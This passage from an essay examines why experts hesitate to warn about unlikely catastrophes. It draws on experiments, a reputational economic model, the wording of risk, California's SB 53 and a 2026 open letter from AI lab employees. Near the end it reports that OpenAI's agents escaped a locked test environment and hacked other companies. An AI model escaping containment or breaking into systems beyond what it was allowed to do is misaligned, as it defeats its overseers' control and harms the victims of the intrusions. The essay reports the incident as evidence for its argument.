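- If it does not, that probability falls from 50% to 49% (0.95 ÷ 1.949).

A reasonable observer would think much better of someone who warned of an unlikely disaster if it happened, and only very slightly worse of them if it didn't. So if people judge warners more favorably after a disaster than after a false alarm, the difference could be mostly credit for being right. To show that false alarms bring unfair blame, researchers would need a third group that judged the warning without learning what happened. People who learned it was a false alarm would have to rate it more than a point or two lower than that group did.

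Kat Woods makes a similar recommendation in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, which advises villagers not to "over-update" when no wolf appears, and to ask how likely a wolf is now. But in the example above, 50 separate 5% warnings without a disaster would cut the probability that the expert is reliable from 50% to about 7%. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet, in *how much should the ideal person*, therefore suggests scoring the track records of people and movements, so that nobody has to denounce a warner over one danger that never materialized or excuse an endless series of them.

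Working forecasters describe this kind of pressure in interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024). One spoke of "a reputational risk to being wrong", and another complained that "all the blame accumulates on forecasting". A third recalled the British politician Nigel Lawson disparaging the whole industry in a newspaper after oil price forecasts had gone badly wrong. These accounts support the claim that public errors hurt forecasters' reputations. But because the interviewees make many kinds of forecast, their accounts are weaker evidence that fear of such harm keeps anyone from reporting a 1% risk.

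### How far the experiments support the explanation

The main weakness of the storm design is that probability and severity change together. The unlikely storm would kill 100 times as many people as the likely one, and predicting 100 million deaths may sound alarmist at any probability. The policymaker study has the same problem. Losing $100 million could also bankrupt a small municipality, so the two threats are not equally serious to someone who wants to avoid ruin.

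Caviola and colleagues had a good reason for this design. If both storms had killed a million people, the likely one would have deserved far more attention, and participants might have feared blame for warning about the unlikely one simply because that warning was less worthwhile. A future study could avoid this problem with equally deadly storms by varying the cost of preparation. If both storms would kill a million people, preparing for the 1% storm could cost $100 million and preparing for the 99% storm $9.9 billion. Preparing for either storm would then cost $10,000 per expected death.

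The virus study avoids the problem because it varied only anonymity. It is the clearest evidence that reputation matters, but the evidence that reputation matters *more for unlikely risks* depends on studies that also varied severity. The team's other results make the account more plausible. People were more willing to warn when others had already done so or when objective evidence supported the warning, as one would expect if they feared that others would question their judgment.

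People may also hesitate for the public's sake. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less likely to comply with weather warnings. An expert who knows this might keep quiet about a 1% risk so that people will listen when the danger is greater. That motive cannot easily explain the virus result, since an anonymous false alarm also makes people less likely to heed later warnings. It could explain part of the result if experts want to protect their credibility for a later, more important warning.

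All of these studies also measure what people say they would do in imagined cases. No participant actually lost a quarter of a month's income or was named in a newspaper. A real expert has a career at stake, which could make the effect larger, but also has colleagues, professional duties and much better knowledge of the risk, which could make it smaller. The very small p-values (below 0.0001 in the storm and policymaker studies) mean that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences of 0.43 and 0.27 points, but they don't help predict how real experts would behave.

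Even if blame is real, people may overestimate it. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had tried and failed to reproduce a finding. Some imagined the finding was their own and rated how other scientists would see them. The rest imagined it was someone else's and rated how they would see that scientist. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more damage to reputation, the first group's ratings averaged 2.87 and the second's 2.24.

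The comparison is imperfect because scientists may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are, and a failed replication does not waste $10 billion of public money. But it shows that we still need evidence on whether warners predict blame accurately. The study of judges and lawyers found that they view a warning less favourably after a false alarm than after a disaster. Even if part of that difference is blame for the false alarm, warners might still expect more blame than they would get. Testing this would require some people to predict the blame in a scenario and others to assign it in the same scenario, using the same scale. If warners turned out to be too pessimistic, telling them so might encourage some of them to speak.

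### An economic model of cautious experts

This kind of silence can also arise without outcome bias. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who cares about reputation and chooses between recommending a safe option and a risky one, such as a standard treatment or an experimental procedure. If the organisation adopts the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked, and the expert's reputation rises by *G* after a success or falls by *L* after a failure. If the expert recommends the safe option, nobody learns anything and the expert's reputation doesn't change.

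With a probability *p* of success, recommending the risky option pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. The expert therefore speaks up only if *p* exceeds a cutoff:

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Lukyanov and Vlasova do not discuss disasters, but their formula applies to them if "success" means that the disaster happens and proves the warner right. Warning of a 1% risk is then worthwhile for an expert only if they would gain more than 99 times as much by being right as they would lose by being wrong. For a 5% risk, the gain must be more than 19 times the loss, and for a 99% risk, only about a hundredth of it. This matches the pattern in the storm study. It also means that the public would hear only from experts whose estimates are above the cutoff, and might conclude that smaller risks do not exist.

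Outcome bias further discourages warnings by increasing *L*. The reasonable observer in the Bayes example raised the probability that the expert was reliable by 48 percentage points after a disaster and lowered it by 1.3 points after a false alarm. The ratio of about 38 is about twice the 19 required for a warning about a 5% risk, so an expert facing such observers would gain from speaking.

Lukyanov and Vlasova also show that the cutoff for speaking rises with an expert's reputation if the penalty for failure grows enough relative to the reward for success as reputation increases. Suppose a junior expert would gain 4 points of reputation from being right and lose 1 from being wrong, while a famous one would gain 2 and lose 3. The junior expert speaks if the chance of being right is at least 20% (1 ÷ 5), and the famous one only if it is at least 60% (3 ÷ 5). The cutoff doesn't always rise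 with reputation, and if success helps an established expert more than failure hurts, the famous expert may be more willing to speak than the junior one.

An organisation can lower the cutoff by paying a bonus for advice that proves right. If *G* and *L* were equal, the bonus for a warning with a 1% chance of proving right would need to be worth 98 times *L*.

Two of the model's assumptions fit disasters poorly. In the basic version, the expert cares only about reputation and the bonus, whereas most participants in the virus study presumably wanted to save lives. Lukyanov and Vlasova consider an extension in which the expert also cares about the outcome, which can counteract the caution. The model also assumes that silence is always safe. But a storm arrives whether or not anybody warned of it, and people may then ask who knew. Their judgments can be harsh. In an experiment on flood precautions,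 three quarters of those judging beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions, but most of those judging after a flood found the decision not to take them negligent.

If an expert who stays silent before a disaster is penalized by an amount *S*, the cutoff falls to *L* ÷ (*G* + *S* + *L*), so a large enough penalty would make it worthwhile to warn about even a 1% risk. The penalty can encourage warnings only if others can find out what the expert knew, but the policymakers in Caviola and colleagues' study imagined that only they knew about the risk.

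## What makes warning easier, and how this applies to AI

The people who build AI systems may be the first to notice if those systems become dangerous. For one study in "Crying wolf", Caviola and colleagues therefore recruited 500 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers considered possible harms from advanced AI, such as job losses, the suffering of AI systems and catastrophes, and imagined warning society and the government about them over the next five years. The two risks were equally important to prepare for, but one was unlikely and severe while the other was likely and moderate. The researchers worried more about criticism when warning of the unlikely risk than when warning of the likely one (3.56 versus 2.96).

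As in the storm study, severity varied along with likelihood, so the difference may not come from likelihood alone. The study also measured worry about criticism, but not whether that worry keeps researchers from publishing warnings. The results are from 2024 or earlier, and AI researchers may have become more comfortable with such warnings since then.

### What helped in the experiments

People were much more willing to warn of an unlikely, large-scale risk when others had already done so. Caviola and colleagues attribute this to blame, since someone who joins others in warning will not be the only one criticised if nothing happens. But earlier warnings are also evidence that the risk is real, so they would encourage people to speak up even if they didn't care about their reputation.

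Objective evidence also made warning easier. If an asteroid is visible in the sky, nobody can accuse an astronomer of inventing it, even if it misses. Unfortunately, many of the largest risks are known only through models and expert judgment, so this protection is often unavailable where it is most needed.

The team also asked participants to judge someone who had warned of a risk that never materialised. Participants found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had included how likely the risk was. Giving a figure such as 5% lets an expert point out afterwards that the event was always unlikely, rather than leaving people free to assume that the prediction was confident and wrong.

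### How one warning can lead to others

In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed that a single warner can set off a cascade. The following illustration is invented, but it shows the mechanism. Five experts are privately worried about the same risk:

- Ana thinks disaster is likely and will speak alone.
- Ben will speak once one other expert has spoken.
- Carla will speak once two have.
- David will speak once three have.
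- Elif will speak once four have.

When Ana speaks, that is enough for Ben to speak too, and soon all five experts have gone public. But if Ben waited for two others instead of one, nobody would follow Ana, even though only Ben's willingness would have changed. The public would then see a lone eccentric instead of a united profession.

It therefore helps if experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, because the most worried can go first. Caviola gives the real example of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology, which made it easier for others to do the same. But the first estimate the public hears then comes from the most worried expert and may be far from typical. The number of experts who warn can also mislead. Ben's and Carla's warnings add evidence if they had their own and were only waiting for others to speak first, but if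 Ana's warning convinced them, all three warnings rest on her evidence.

### Why "unlikely" can be the wrong word

Calling a risk "unlikely", the obvious way to follow the advice about stating the odds, can make a scientist seem to disagree with colleagues. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the word for probabilities below 33%. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested its effect in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 British residents read a scientist's statement about rising temperatures. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues and 22% thought the scientist agreed. When the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it, 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 47% thought the scientist agreed.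 Both groups took the phrases to mean a probability of roughly 20%.

Juanchich and colleagues explain the difference by what each phrase leads readers to think about. "Unlikely" makes them think of reasons the event won't happen, while "a small possibility" makes them think of reasons it might. People also often use "unlikely" to contradict somebody who seems too confident.

Another experiment tested four versions of an IPCC projection on 802 participants. They estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the projection, and said whether it made them think more about warming reaching 3 °C or about warming staying below 3 °C.

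| Wording | Scientists thought to agree | Participants who focused on warming reaching 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| "Small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
| "10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

A positive phrase or a number therefore avoids most of the problem. A number is also clearer, since some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. Including a number may also build trust. According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability.

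These results refine Caviola and colleagues' advice without contradicting it. Caviola and colleagues compared a warner who gave a likelihood with one who did not, while Juanchich and colleagues compared different ways of giving a likelihood. A warner could follow both sets of findings by saying, "There is a 2% chance of this, and it is worth preparing for."

Better wording may help less with warnings about AI, though. In a further experiment with 873 people, the choice of phrase had little or no effect on perceived consensus when the projected change was greater than participants expected. Human extinction caused by AI would exceed what many people expect. In the experiment shown in the table, wording also made no difference to how concerned participants were.

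A positive phrase can also produce more false alarms. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, had 55 students decide whether to evacuate people threatened by landslides. With positive phrases, the students less often failed to evacuate before a landslide (6% of decisions, versus 11% with negative phrases) but more often ordered needless evacuations (31% versus 17%). They still scored more points overall with positive phrases, because a missed landslide lost them 50 points and a needless evacuation only 5. When a community had stayed put and a landslide had struck, students blamed forecasters less for positive phrases. Nobody has shown that the same phrases reduce blame after a false alarm.

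### Anonymous warnings and routine requests

Caviola and colleagues propose that institutions let experts warn anonymously. The public would see each expert's estimate, arguments and evidence, along with their expertise and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, but not their name.

Outside an experiment, a government might ignore an anonymous warning because it is hard to trust. Readers can't check an anonymous expert's past predictions or ask who pays them. Anonymity also removes the fear of embarrassment, which discourages careless warnings as well as justified ones. An independent body could verify credentials, and a permanent pseudonym would let an expert build a track record. In a small field, however, even a short description of someone's expertise may reveal who they are.

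A different proposal is for institutions to regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones. Experts who answer are then doing their job rather than raising an alarm. The answers also create a record of what each expert knew, so keeping quiet about a danger is no longer safe. However, if 200 experts list ten risks each, somebody has to sort through 2,000 entries, and experts may list everything they can think of to protect themselves.

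### What California's SB 53 protects

California has put parts of both proposals into law. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these larger companies to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and to update an employee who reports one every month on the investigation. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

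Employees can also go to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This is narrower than what Caviola and colleagues have in mind. Reports go to the company or to officials, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests, so other experts may never learn that somebody has already warned. The quarterly summaries come from the company rather than from asking each expert. Most importantly, the law protects employees from their employer but can do little about the public ridicule that participants in the experiments feared.

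The statute may also offer the least protection for warnings about unlikely risks. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The statute sets no minimum probability, so an employee who sees a 1% chance of disaster cannot be sure that the risk qualifies.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies a related gap. An employee needs only "good faith" to use the anonymous channel, but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but speculative worry could therefore use the channel, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the same section. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who these employees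 are, but contractors are not included. LawAI also notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can sue for damages.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A joint letter spreads blame across many people without hiding who they are. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published one called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond human understanding or control once AI research is automated. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress, but they do not ask for a pause.

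When akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list on the first day, it listed 1,134 people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August 2 it listed 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The letter's circumstances were close to those that made warning easier in the experiments. The signatories were not the first to warn, since experts had signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and more than 50,000 people had backed a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. There was also new evidence from OpenAI, which had disclosed a week before the letter that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the signatories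 asked only for preparation, a false alarm would waste relatively little.

Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names, and the list gives only their employers. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified. Relying on the organisers' checks is one way for readers to trust anonymous sources. The 24% does not measure fear of blame, because people have many reasons for wanting privacy. The other 76% do not show that the fear is weak either, since an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive.

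To get so many signatures, the letter had to be worded vaguely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the text was "softpedaling" and compared it to engineers who suspect that a bridge will collapse and begin by praising the commute. Thezvi also wanted stronger language, but argued that the letter was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories.

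Those signatories disagree widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*.

The letter gives no probability, so its signatories also lack the protection that stating one seems to provide. If nothing goes wrong, critics can claim that a thousand experts predicted disaster, and Sawyer will have no stated probability to cite in response. A future letter could print each signatory's estimate, or at least the range of estimates.

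The lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws have since called on the companies to coordinate on pacing, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Their letter could be a further step in a cascade, but they also cited alarming behaviour by AI models, which might have prompted them to write anyway.

### Warners who think catastrophe is likely

"Crying wolf" is about people who warn of a disaster they think probably won't happen, which describes only some of those who warn about AI. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to be proved right, so they should worry less about a false alarm, as participants who warned of the likely storm did.

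Extinction is different, however, because nobody would be left to credit the warner. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, that makes *G*, the reward for being right, zero. The cutoff *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*) then becomes 1, so a warner cannot expect to gain reputation, however likely the disaster. A successful warning may also go uncredited, because if society takes precautions and survives, people may conclude that there was no danger. Warners who expect catastrophe must therefore be motivated mainly by the wish to prevent it, or hope that smaller incidents will vindicate them first.

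People who give low estimates of extinction risk have more trouble persuading others. An expert who puts the risk at 5% is giving the same estimate as the median American, who thinks the risk should reach 30% before prevention becomes society's highest priority. Being honest about the odds may protect an expert's reputation but fail to persuade the audience.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

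Critics often cite GPT-2, an early language model, as a false alarm that makes later warnings less credible. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because of concerns about misuse, then released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some people who worry about AI also fear that false alarms hurt credibility, and they urge advocates to hedge their claims. Others reply that heavily hedged warnings will never produce urgent political action, and that decades without a nuclear war have not discredited the people who warn of one.

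Katja Grace, who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, rejects the framing of the accusation of crying wolf. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Grace knows of no one in AI safety who cried wolf over an earlier GPT model, but regrets the temptation to say so. That denial concedes that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful, and it probably makes people afraid to give another.

Grace's proposal to score track records could use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If no disaster occurs, a warner who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 (0.05²), which is nearly perfect, while one who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81 (0.9²), which is poor. Warnings about GPT-2 cannot be scored this way without a stated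 probability.

Scoring forecasts is of limited use for extinction risk. Until a disaster happens, someone who says 5% and someone who says 0.1% both have nearly perfect scores, and nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Scoring would work better for smaller events, such as whether an AI system will escape a test environment by a given date.

Some critics object to discussing existential risk at all, whether or not any forecast has failed. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged attention to present harms. Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price argues that society should accept no higher risk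 from a technology that might kill everyone. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that this is a reason to rely on experts, and that many leading AI scientists are worried.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also favour talking about present harms, but for tactical reasons. They accept that AI could cause extinction but argue that saying so fails to mobilise the public, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. In a test of messages with 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

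Concrete harms also suit a nervous warner because a harm that has already happened can't turn out to be a false alarm. But the message test measured what persuades people, not which dangers are greatest. A campaign about children and chatbots might lead to rules on chatbots that do nothing to keep more powerful systems under control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over everyday harms to grow into demand for broader safeguards, but the message test could not establish that. Their argument that loss of control is too abstract has also weakened since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems and gave warners a concrete example.
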